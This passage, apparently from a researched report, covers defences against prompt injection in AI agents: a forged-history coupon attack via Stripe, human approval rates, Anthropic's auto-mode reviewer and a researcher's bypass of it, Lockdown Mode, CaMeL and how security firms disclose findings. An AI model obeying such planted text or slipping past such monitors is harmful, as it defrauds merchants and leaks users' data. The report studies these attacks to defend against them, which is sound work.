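2. At the start of a session, Toolshed would offer the assistant its subset of tools. If the subset had no coupon tool, the attack would end here.
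3. If the tool was available, the model might read the forged history and generate a call for a $50,000 coupon.
4. The software would read the tool's label, find that it changes live systems and hold the call for review.
5. A person would see the request, whatever consent the forged history contained, and approve or reject it.
6. If the person approved the request by mistake, the coupon would exist. Smokescreen would not prevent this, since creating a coupon doesn't send data to an unapproved host.

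Texting the code to the attacker would be a separate sensitive action under Bullen's rule of thumb, so it would need its own approval.

The design depends on accurate labels. If a developer marked the coupon tool as harmless, the call at step 4 would run without review. The labels in Bullen's example also apply to tools rather than individual calls, so a $5 coupon and a $50,000 coupon would be treated the same unless another rule checked the amount.

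A larger gap is that some agents write their own code and contact Stripe's internal services directly, without using a labelled tool. Bullen described Stripe's answer as unfinished. The company was considering routing all connections out of such an agent's sandbox through a proxy and labelling the services they reach.

Stripe contains its own coding agents, called minions, by running them on isolated machines without access to real customer data, live services or the unrestricted internet. A mistake can therefore damage little outside one machine, and Stripe lets the agents run without confirmation prompts. People review the finished code instead. The shop's assistant could not work this way, because refunding a real customer requires access to the real payment account.

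### What the restrictions do to ordinary work

Much of Bullen's talk was about keeping restricted agents useful. Instead of giving agents live web access, Stripe lets them search through OpenAI, which returns stored results without opening pages on request. Bullen conceded that this mostly means trusting OpenAI instead, since it still receives the search terms.

The agent can queue requests for sensitive actions for review and continue with other work. This reduces interruptions but not the number of decisions, and a person who reviews thirty refunds in one sitting may look at each one less closely. The agent can also carry out reversible actions immediately and let a person undo them later. An owner could delete an unused coupon, but could not recall a text message or reclaim the goods after someone had redeemed the coupon. Bullen also suggested adding a language model as a reviewer, which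 could reject obviously bad requests before they reached a person.

The summary of the talk gives no figures for attacks stopped, requests wrongly approved or time lost, so the case for Stripe's design depends on the reasoning behind it.

### A coupon limit for the shop

In its current instructions, Stripe marks refunds and several kinds of money transfer as requiring human confirmation, but not creating coupons or promotion codes. It also advises merchants to turn on tool approval in their own client and to be careful when combining Stripe's server with others. A merchant who ignores this advice could still be exposed to the coupon attack.

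From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server will no longer accept full-access secret keys, the kind used in the demonstration. This removes access that the assistant doesn't need, but an assistant that issues coupons still needs permission to create them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised.

A limit on amounts would help more. If the shop restricted the assistant's key to ten coupons a day, each worth at most $20, the total face value of a day's coupons could not exceed $200, even if an attacker fully deceived the model. The attack's success rate would affect how often the shop lost money, but not this daily maximum.

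That calculation assumes each coupon works only once. According to Stripe's *Create a coupon*, the maximum number of redemptions is an optional setting, and a discount on a subscription can last forever. The possible discount from one day's coupons is:

coupons × value of each × redemptions of each × payments discounted per redemption

If each coupon can be redeemed a hundred times, for one payment each time, the $200 becomes $20,000. The limit must therefore also require single-use coupons that apply to only one payment. It must cover percentage discounts too, since a coupon for 100 percent off has no face value in dollars.

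The permissions in Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, which covers tools for moving money, specify a resource and whether the agent can read or write, but they don't set amounts. To enforce the $200 limit, an owner would probably need a small program between the assistant and Stripe. The program would hold the real key and check each request, and the assistant would have no other access to the account. The program would also have to count simultaneous requests correctly, or it could accept two of them as the tenth coupon of the day.

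The assistant could no longer offer a $50 apology without the owner's approval, and the eleventh unhappy customer each day would have to wait. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance before any honest customer wrote in. The owner still needs to check the coupon list, because unnoticed losses of $200 a day would add up to $6,000 in a month.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

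Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of human confirmation in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It uses a language model to judge each tool call and blocks those that appear destructive or otherwise risky. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the full comparison:

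| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5 percent. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tired human to the automatic reviewer would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw far fewer requests might do better, since testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

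The difference between 13.6 and 89 percent is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their own code. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it announced in the same post that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't identify the vendor or who chose the dangerous commands.

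More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands. A reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but would have been useless. Anthropic does give a comparable figure for Claude Code users, who reject 3 percent of ordinary permission requests. One customer, Gusto, found that auto mode blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

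The study is good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is less informative about a shop owner who sees two coupon requests a day and knows what each should be worth. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher rate than for individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read a request more carefully when the decision is larger.

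Auto mode relies on a model's judgement for protection, so it is not containment. When Apollo Research, a safety firm, tested it with synthetic attacks, auto mode missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points to the 11 percent of commands it would have allowed in the study. He also doubts that it could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal part of the task. A separate evaluation, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, did not fully convince him, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

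Anthropic has extended auto mode to most Claude apps as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to an October 2026 update to its post. The published figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well auto mode would judge a coupon.

### Stopping data on the way out

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing data instead of trying to recognise attacks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI Help* that the company began offering it to personal and small business accounts in June 2026. He welcomed it because its restrictions don't depend on a model that an attacker could deceive. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined attacker.

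OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. With the setting on, ChatGPT may not display images in its regular answers. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature that searches many sources to write a long report. ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads, but it can't download files itself.

These limits should have stopped the last step of the chain that sent an invented birthday to a researcher's server, since ChatGPT would not have contacted that server live. They leave several other risks open:

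- Hostile text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and can still make an answer false.
- In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps keep working if an administrator has enabled them.
- Memory and the sharing of conversations stay as they were.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, keeps its network access.

A phishing message like the one in the bunq app could still appear, because it needs no outgoing connection until the user acts on it. The coupon attack could also work in a managed workspace that allowed writing to Stripe. OpenAI warns that any write action can leak data if an outsider can see its effect.

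Lockdown Mode rules out current news, live price comparisons and the shopping agent. On personal and small business accounts, it also blocks many actions in connected apps, so the crockery shop's assistant would lose much of its purpose. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical but also lets them remove the protection just when a task requires live access to untrusted pages.

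Companies that limit outgoing connections by address need a list of addresses to trust. Smokescreen's documentation warns that its list applies only to host names written in requests, and that blocking IP addresses needs a separate setting. Apache Magpie's documentation cautions that its similar gateway checks the host but not what the agent sends there. An approved host is therefore safe only if attackers can't read what arrives at it. Lists also go out of date. Willison describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed, and security researchers registered it and received customer data.

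Developers also need to attack rules about individual web addresses as persistently as they attack models. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a gap in the rules for Claude's web_fetch tool, even though the rules had worked exactly as written. Anthropic had since closed the gap.

### Letting in fewer strangers

An application can also limit which outsiders can send text to the model. The later iMessage plugin for Claude Code accepts messages only from approved contacts, or only from the user. According to Anthropic, the user can change the list of approved contacts only by typing a command in the terminal, so an incoming message can't add its sender to the list by persuading the model.

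A list of approved contacts identifies the account that sent a message, but not where its text came from. In Zenity's WhatsApp attack, the messages came from the victim's own account, so they would have gotten through to a friend whose list included the victim. An approved contact might also forward hostile text without noticing it. The list also blocks messages from new customers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) treats restricted senders as one of several options. An agent that works unsupervised has to give up one of the rule's three properties, so the crockery shop could choose among three versions of its assistant:

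| What the assistant gives up | What it could still do | What work becomes slower or impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy input | Issue refunds on the owner's instructions | The owner has to read the texts |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Answer general questions about delivery and care | It can't look up or refund an order |
| Changes and external communication | Read complaints and draft replies and refunds | A person has to send or approve each one |

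Meta allows an agent to switch between these configurations during a session if the developer manages the switch carefully. For example, an agent might research a product on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. The loss of communication has to come first because any hostile text from the research is still in the context window when the agent opens the files.

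Meta doesn't regard the rule as complete protection. A user may approve a request blindly, as most of Anthropic's testers did, and an agent without any dangerous tool can still give a false answer. Meta also admits that the rule fits some useful agents poorly, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. An agent might need such text when the shop's owner asks it to refund everyone who texted that their order arrived broken. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the system as splitting the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

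1. The privileged model sees the owner's request but none of the texts. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the texts, find the order number in each, check whether the customer reports damage, look up the price and issue the refund.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and fetches the texts.
3. The quarantined model reads each text and extracts the order number and the type of complaint. It has no tools and can't send instructions to the privileged model.
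4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy might require the refund amount to come from the order record instead of a customer's text.

If one of the texts contained a demand for a $50,000 coupon, the application would not create it, because the plan has no step that creates coupons. The same would be true if the owner had asked only for a summary of the morning's messages.

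The provenance tags matter because an attacker may not need to change the plan. If the owner asks the assistant to email an invoice, hostile text could change only the address. Separating the two models would not prevent that, but a policy could refuse an address that came from a stranger's text. CaMeL's interpreter acts on the tags. The iMessage extension also recorded provenance correctly, but no software acted on it in the coupon attack.

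*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all prompt injection attacks in *AgentDojo*, with little change in the number of tasks completed. That result doesn't show how well a company's own policies would work. But CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording, so rewording an attack helps much less than it did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

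CaMeL can't detect an ordinary lie. A customer whose plates arrived intact can text that they broke, and the quarantined model will extract the complaint accurately. The shop would have the same problem with a human assistant. In either case, it would need to ask for photographs or limit refunds per customer.

Someone also has to write the policies. A strict policy will block legitimate requests, such as a customer asking to have the receipt sent to a new address, while a loose one will let bad values through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to check a plan fully before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that ordinary sandboxes also take work, because each new capability has to be configured.

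The plan also restricts what the owner can ask for. A request such as "do whatever the supplier's email says" can't work as intended, because the privileged model would have to choose the actions before anyone had read the email. Even "deal with the overnight complaints" is too vague. The owner would have to decide in advance which complaints deserve a refund and which only an apology, or read the unusual ones personally.

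## How security firms and developers report their findings

Most of what an owner can learn about these attacks and safeguards comes from companies with something to sell. A security firm benefits when an attack looks serious and common, and may offer the remedy in the same post, while a developer benefits when its own product looks safe. These interests don't make a result false, and if a firm publishes enough detail, others can check whether its attack works. It is harder to check how many attempts failed, how many products the firm tried before it found a weak one, or whether a developer chose easy attacks for its tests.

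### The dispute over General Analysis

When rhavaeis posted the coupon demonstration on Hacker News in July 2025, several commenters objected to the firm's motives. One, grrowl, called the post an ad. Another, CGamesPlay, accused such companies of promoting the least secure set-up so they could sell a product to patch it.

Nilithus thought the criticism was unfair, because the post described serious flaws and mentioned the firm's product only in its last section. Tokumei-no-hito asked whether the critics considered every published vulnerability an ad for the researcher who found it.

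For raincole, the answer depended on the remedy the post recommended, which was the firm's own MCP guard. The post described this filter for tool calls as free and open source. Tokumei-no-hito asked whether a researcher with a free patch should keep it to himself. Then raincole pointed out that the guard sent the user's requests to the firm's server for moderation, and Tokumei-no-hito conceded that it was therefore not an open patch.

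That objection is more useful to an owner than the complaint about advertising. Installing the guard included logging in to an account, which is consistent with a hosted service but doesn't show what data the guard sent. If raincole was right, the crockery shop would be sending its customers' texts and refund details to another company to protect them from theft. A classifier that runs on the shop's own computer, as AgentRedGuard can, would avoid this.

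A commenter called qainsights praised the post but found it unclear whether the firm had privately told Anthropic or Stripe before publishing. The only reply was a joke that AI companies hadn't notified the world either. rhavaeis answered two other comments in the thread but not this one.

Private notice would have had some value even though neither company had a conventional bug to fix. Anthropic could have changed how its application handled approvals, and Stripe could have replaced the example configuration that gave Claude full access. On the other hand, charcircuit called the attack a rehash of a flaw that all language models share, and private notice does little against a weakness that is already public. But the forged labels were specific to one extension, so the post gave attackers something new.

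### What the other firms disclosed

By convention, security researchers tell the affected company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish. The firms that reported the best-known cases differ in how much they disclosed about this process and about what didn't work.

| Firm and target | Notice before publication | Reported outcome | Reported failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Analysis, Claude with Stripe | Unclear | None | Claude did not act on the plain request |
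| Blue41, bunq | Yes, no date given | A repair that the firm and the bank checked together | The bank's guardrails caught a simple attempt |
| Rein Security, unnamed retailer | 13 March 2026 | No repair by 16 July 2026 | The chat box had a stricter filter than the search field |
| Zenity, Atlas | January 2026 | OpenAI strengthened its protections | Atlas refused to complete the purchase |

Blue41 had bunq's cooperation, which makes its finding more credible, because the bank could have contradicted a false account. The cooperation also gave both companies a reason to describe the episode as a success. Vissers and Van hamme present it as a case study in how their firm helped a bank. They report that the guardrails caught a crude injection with high confidence. This detail keeps readers from assuming that the guardrails did nothing, and it also supports the firm's commercial argument that filters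 need monitoring to back them up.

Rein Security gave the retailer 90 days, ending on 11 June, and published five weeks later, according to SecurityInfoWatch. A deadline normally puts pressure on a slow company, but it has little effect when nobody can identify the company. Rein may have sound legal reasons for withholding the name, since it describes the research as its own initiative, and testing a company's live system without an invitation can be legally risky.

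Zenity told OpenAI about the Atlas attacks roughly seven months before its Black Hat talk. The attacks were part of a study that found more than 20 issues in AI browsers and extensions from five companies, Gulf News reports. Zenity named all five companies. It also reported that Atlas refused to make a purchase, which showed readers that one of OpenAI's controls held.

None of these firms reports how many attempts failed in total, and the individual posts do not show how many products a firm tried. If a firm attacked twenty assistants, broke three and published three accurate posts, readers would still overestimate how easily assistants fail.

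### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Developers have the opposite incentive. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the tool alongside OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs tested the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026 on 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

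Anthropic reports percentages, which can be converted to numbers of successful attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer was 5.83 percent, or 42 out of 720, so there were evidently 720 attempts per model.

| Model | Permission mode | Attack success rate | Implied successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Latest Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three |
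| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, which left little room for it to improve the results. The only two successful attacks both happened without auto mode, but there would be a one in four chance of that even if auto mode had no effect. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode adds protection. More attacks succeeded on Sol without OpenAI's reviewer, and the number fell by about 69 percent when the reviewer was on.

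The comparison between the two companies has other limits, most of which Anthropic states. Trajectory Labs connected both tools to the browser through its own simple integration, so it did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.

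Trajectory Labs didn't share its scenarios with Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't prepare the models for them. Anthropic calls the evaluation independent for this reason. But Anthropic also commissioned the work and published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default, and readers can't know whether the company would have published a bad result.

### How much risk a zero leaves

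A rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The probability of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 720 trials per model, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate is about 0.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would still have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

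But ten runs of one scenario may not be ten independent observations, because a model that ignores a hostile text once will often ignore it again. If a model responded to each scenario the same way every time, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 4 percent. The right figure is probably between the two bounds.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs used. It had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none was written specifically for the models tested. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, far fewer worked. The bounds also don't cover an attacker who practises against auto mode beforehand. Nicholas Carlini, who contributed to Anthropic's post, also co-authored *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of adaptive attacks on published defences.

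The bounds also don't apply to later versions or to other applications, such as the shop's assistant, which has different tools and channels and perhaps no auto mode.

### A request for confirmation, and an answer

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked on Twitter that the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied on his blog on 8 August that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation first. He had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and hoped to be wrong.

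On 26 August, security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. He writes as wunderwuzzi and is presumably the wunderwuzzi23 who had warned about approval fatigue in the coupon thread. In the attack, the user asked Claude to summarise a web page, and Claude ended up running the attacker's code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* explains that each step looked reasonable.

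Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger tested three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times. With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, but even 15 percent is well above the 4 percent bound.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Trajectory Labs measured how well attacks tuned on an older model worked against newer ones, while Rehberger built his attack for the product he was testing. He considered his figures representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive. His result doesn't establish the failure rate of auto mode in general, but it shows that the bound from 72 scenarios is little help to an owner in judging the risk from an attacker who prepares.

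In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and issued a command to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison highlighted this result and agreed with Rehberger that people should run such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That description is much harder to reconcile with Shihipar's joke than with Anthropic's own post, where the company acknowledges near the end that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

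### Evidence that only the developer has

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

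Outsiders can't collect such data, and it covers ordinary work that a staged attack leaves out. However, the percentages count only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful ones falls even if auto mode has prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

Apollo Research's test had a stronger design. Apollo showed Anthropic some successful attacks, Anthropic improved auto mode, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reported that auto mode then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

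### What the system cards measure

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 models | Meta, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | A benchmark by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a tool called Shade, and an internal browser test | An internal set of known attacks | No published test | *AgentDojo* |
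| What the agent used | Tools, code, a computer and a browser | Connectors to other services | – | Simulated services |
| Attempts | Up to 100 or 200 in some tests | A single score | – | No results for repeated attempts |

Developers have released newer models since, so the table describes their practice at that time. Google had published no figure for its models, so the table doesn't show that they were weaker. OpenAI's score can't be compared with Anthropic's, because a model can do well against known attacks and badly against new ones.

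Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely with the test conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, VentureBeat reports. Quoting one of these rates without its conditions could make the model seem much safer or more vulnerable than the full results show.

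The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark that allows comparisons between companies because it tests every model in the same way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the attack success rates within 15 attempts: 2.0 percent for Opus 5, 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4 and 43.9 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the benchmark as Gray Swan's and gives 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, in which its own model came first, but the tenfold difference from Sol is too large to be explained by the card's wording.

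A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. If the 15 attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 38 percent of cases, nearly twice the 20.0 percent in the card. The difference is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If the Trajectory Labs scenarios vary similarly in difficulty, the 4 percent bound for auto mode is more realistic than the 0.4 percent one.

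The Opus 5 card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the success rate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 is nearly immune in the company's own software. The card's result therefore can't confirm the zero successes reported by Trajectory Labs, which tested without the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension.

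Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. In tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. A model can thus get better at resisting instructions planted by third parties while complying more with malicious users, and both risks matter to a shop that lets customers talk to its assistant directly.

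Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose card again covers prompt injection in agents, as Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Opus 5 figures support his second claim for the cases that Gray Swan included.

### What a company's answer means

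Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. A programme's decision on a report does not necessarily reflect how serious the flaw is.

In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a hostile web page could make Google's coding tool, Antigravity, send out a user's credentials. Google's bounty page listed data theft and code execution through the tool's browser agent as "known issues" that it was working to fix, so it paid nothing for reports of them. Another researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data by displaying images. According to Willison, the researcher said Google had classified his report as "intended behavior". In both cases, hostile text could make the tool send private data to an attacker, but Google's label depended on how the data was sent, and only "known issues" implied that a fix was coming.

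Anthropic gave a different reason for not paying Ayush Paul, who had found the gap in the rules for Claude's web_fetch tool. It said it had already identified the problem internally. Bounty programmes have good reason not to pay for known problems, but no outsider could check Anthropic's claim. The company could have settled the matter by publishing the date of its internal record. Even if the claim was true, the gap was still open when Paul used it to extract a user's personal details.

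OpenAI told Zenity that prompt injection was an area of active research and that the company had strengthened Atlas against such attacks earlier in the year. It added that the same protections now covered browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. OpenAI did not classify the flaw or say whether either of Zenity's attacks would now fail.

A company's refusal to pay for a report, as when Google declined reports about its payment protocol, is weak evidence that the flaw is minor. Such refusals may save a company from paying for many variations of one weakness, but they also give researchers less reason to report new variations privately.

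### A flaw that belongs to nobody

Bounty programmes usually require a flaw in one company's product, but a multi-component attack may not involve such a flaw. In the coupon case, Anthropic, Stripe and the fictional owner could each plausibly argue that one of the others should have prevented the coupon.

In the Hacker News thread, raincole blamed the user and argued that asking Anthropic for a solution was like asking Amazon to protect customers who post their access keys online. The comparison is unfair to an owner who followed Stripe's own example configuration. Another commenter, wunderwuzzi23, suggested that a tool's developer should be able to mark it so that an application never calls it without a person's approval. Stripe knows which of its tools are dangerous and Anthropic controls the approval dialog, so this fix would require both companies to take part.

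One company's repair can leave other parts of a system unprotected. In Notion, a note-taking and document service, a researcher used hidden text in a PDF to make the work assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, send out a list of clients. Notion could close that route by restricting its own search tool. But the assistant could also connect to GitHub, Gmail and Jira, and Willison warned that any of these might offer another way to send data out.

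The retailer's assistant depended on the retailer's own servers and a large cloud provider's search service. Rein reported the flaws to the retailer, which was the only company that could fix the weakness if it was an unfiltered search field. If the weakness was in how the cloud service handled outside pages, other companies that use the service could have the same problem, and they have no way to find out while the names of the retailer and the cloud provider remain secret.

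The best company to notify first is usually the one whose application puts a stranger's text and a sensitive tool in the same context window, because that company can see both. That was Anthropic in the coupon case and Notion in the PDF case. The rule doesn't work for Atlas and Rufus, because OpenAI saw the hostile text but Amazon took the order. Gulf News mentions that Zenity reported the problem to OpenAI but doesn't mention a report to Amazon.

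### What a useful report must state

Readers can allow for a company's interest if they know where it could have influenced the result. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs test is better in this respect than most of the security firms' posts, because it gives the versions, the number of scenarios and runs, the model used to tune the attacks, and the results without the safeguard. Besides the technical details needed to repeat an attack, a useful report from either kind of company states:

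- who paid for the work, who decided whether to publish it, and whether the publisher sells the recommended remedy
- what data that remedy sends to its vendor
- which products the researchers failed to break, and how many attempts failed before the published one
- whether the attacker could adapt the hostile text to the model and safeguards under test
- how many different scenarios the test contained, as well as the total number of runs
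- how often the safeguards blocked honest work
- whose components the attack used, when the researchers told each company, and what each one answered
- what each company changed, and who attacked the application again afterwards
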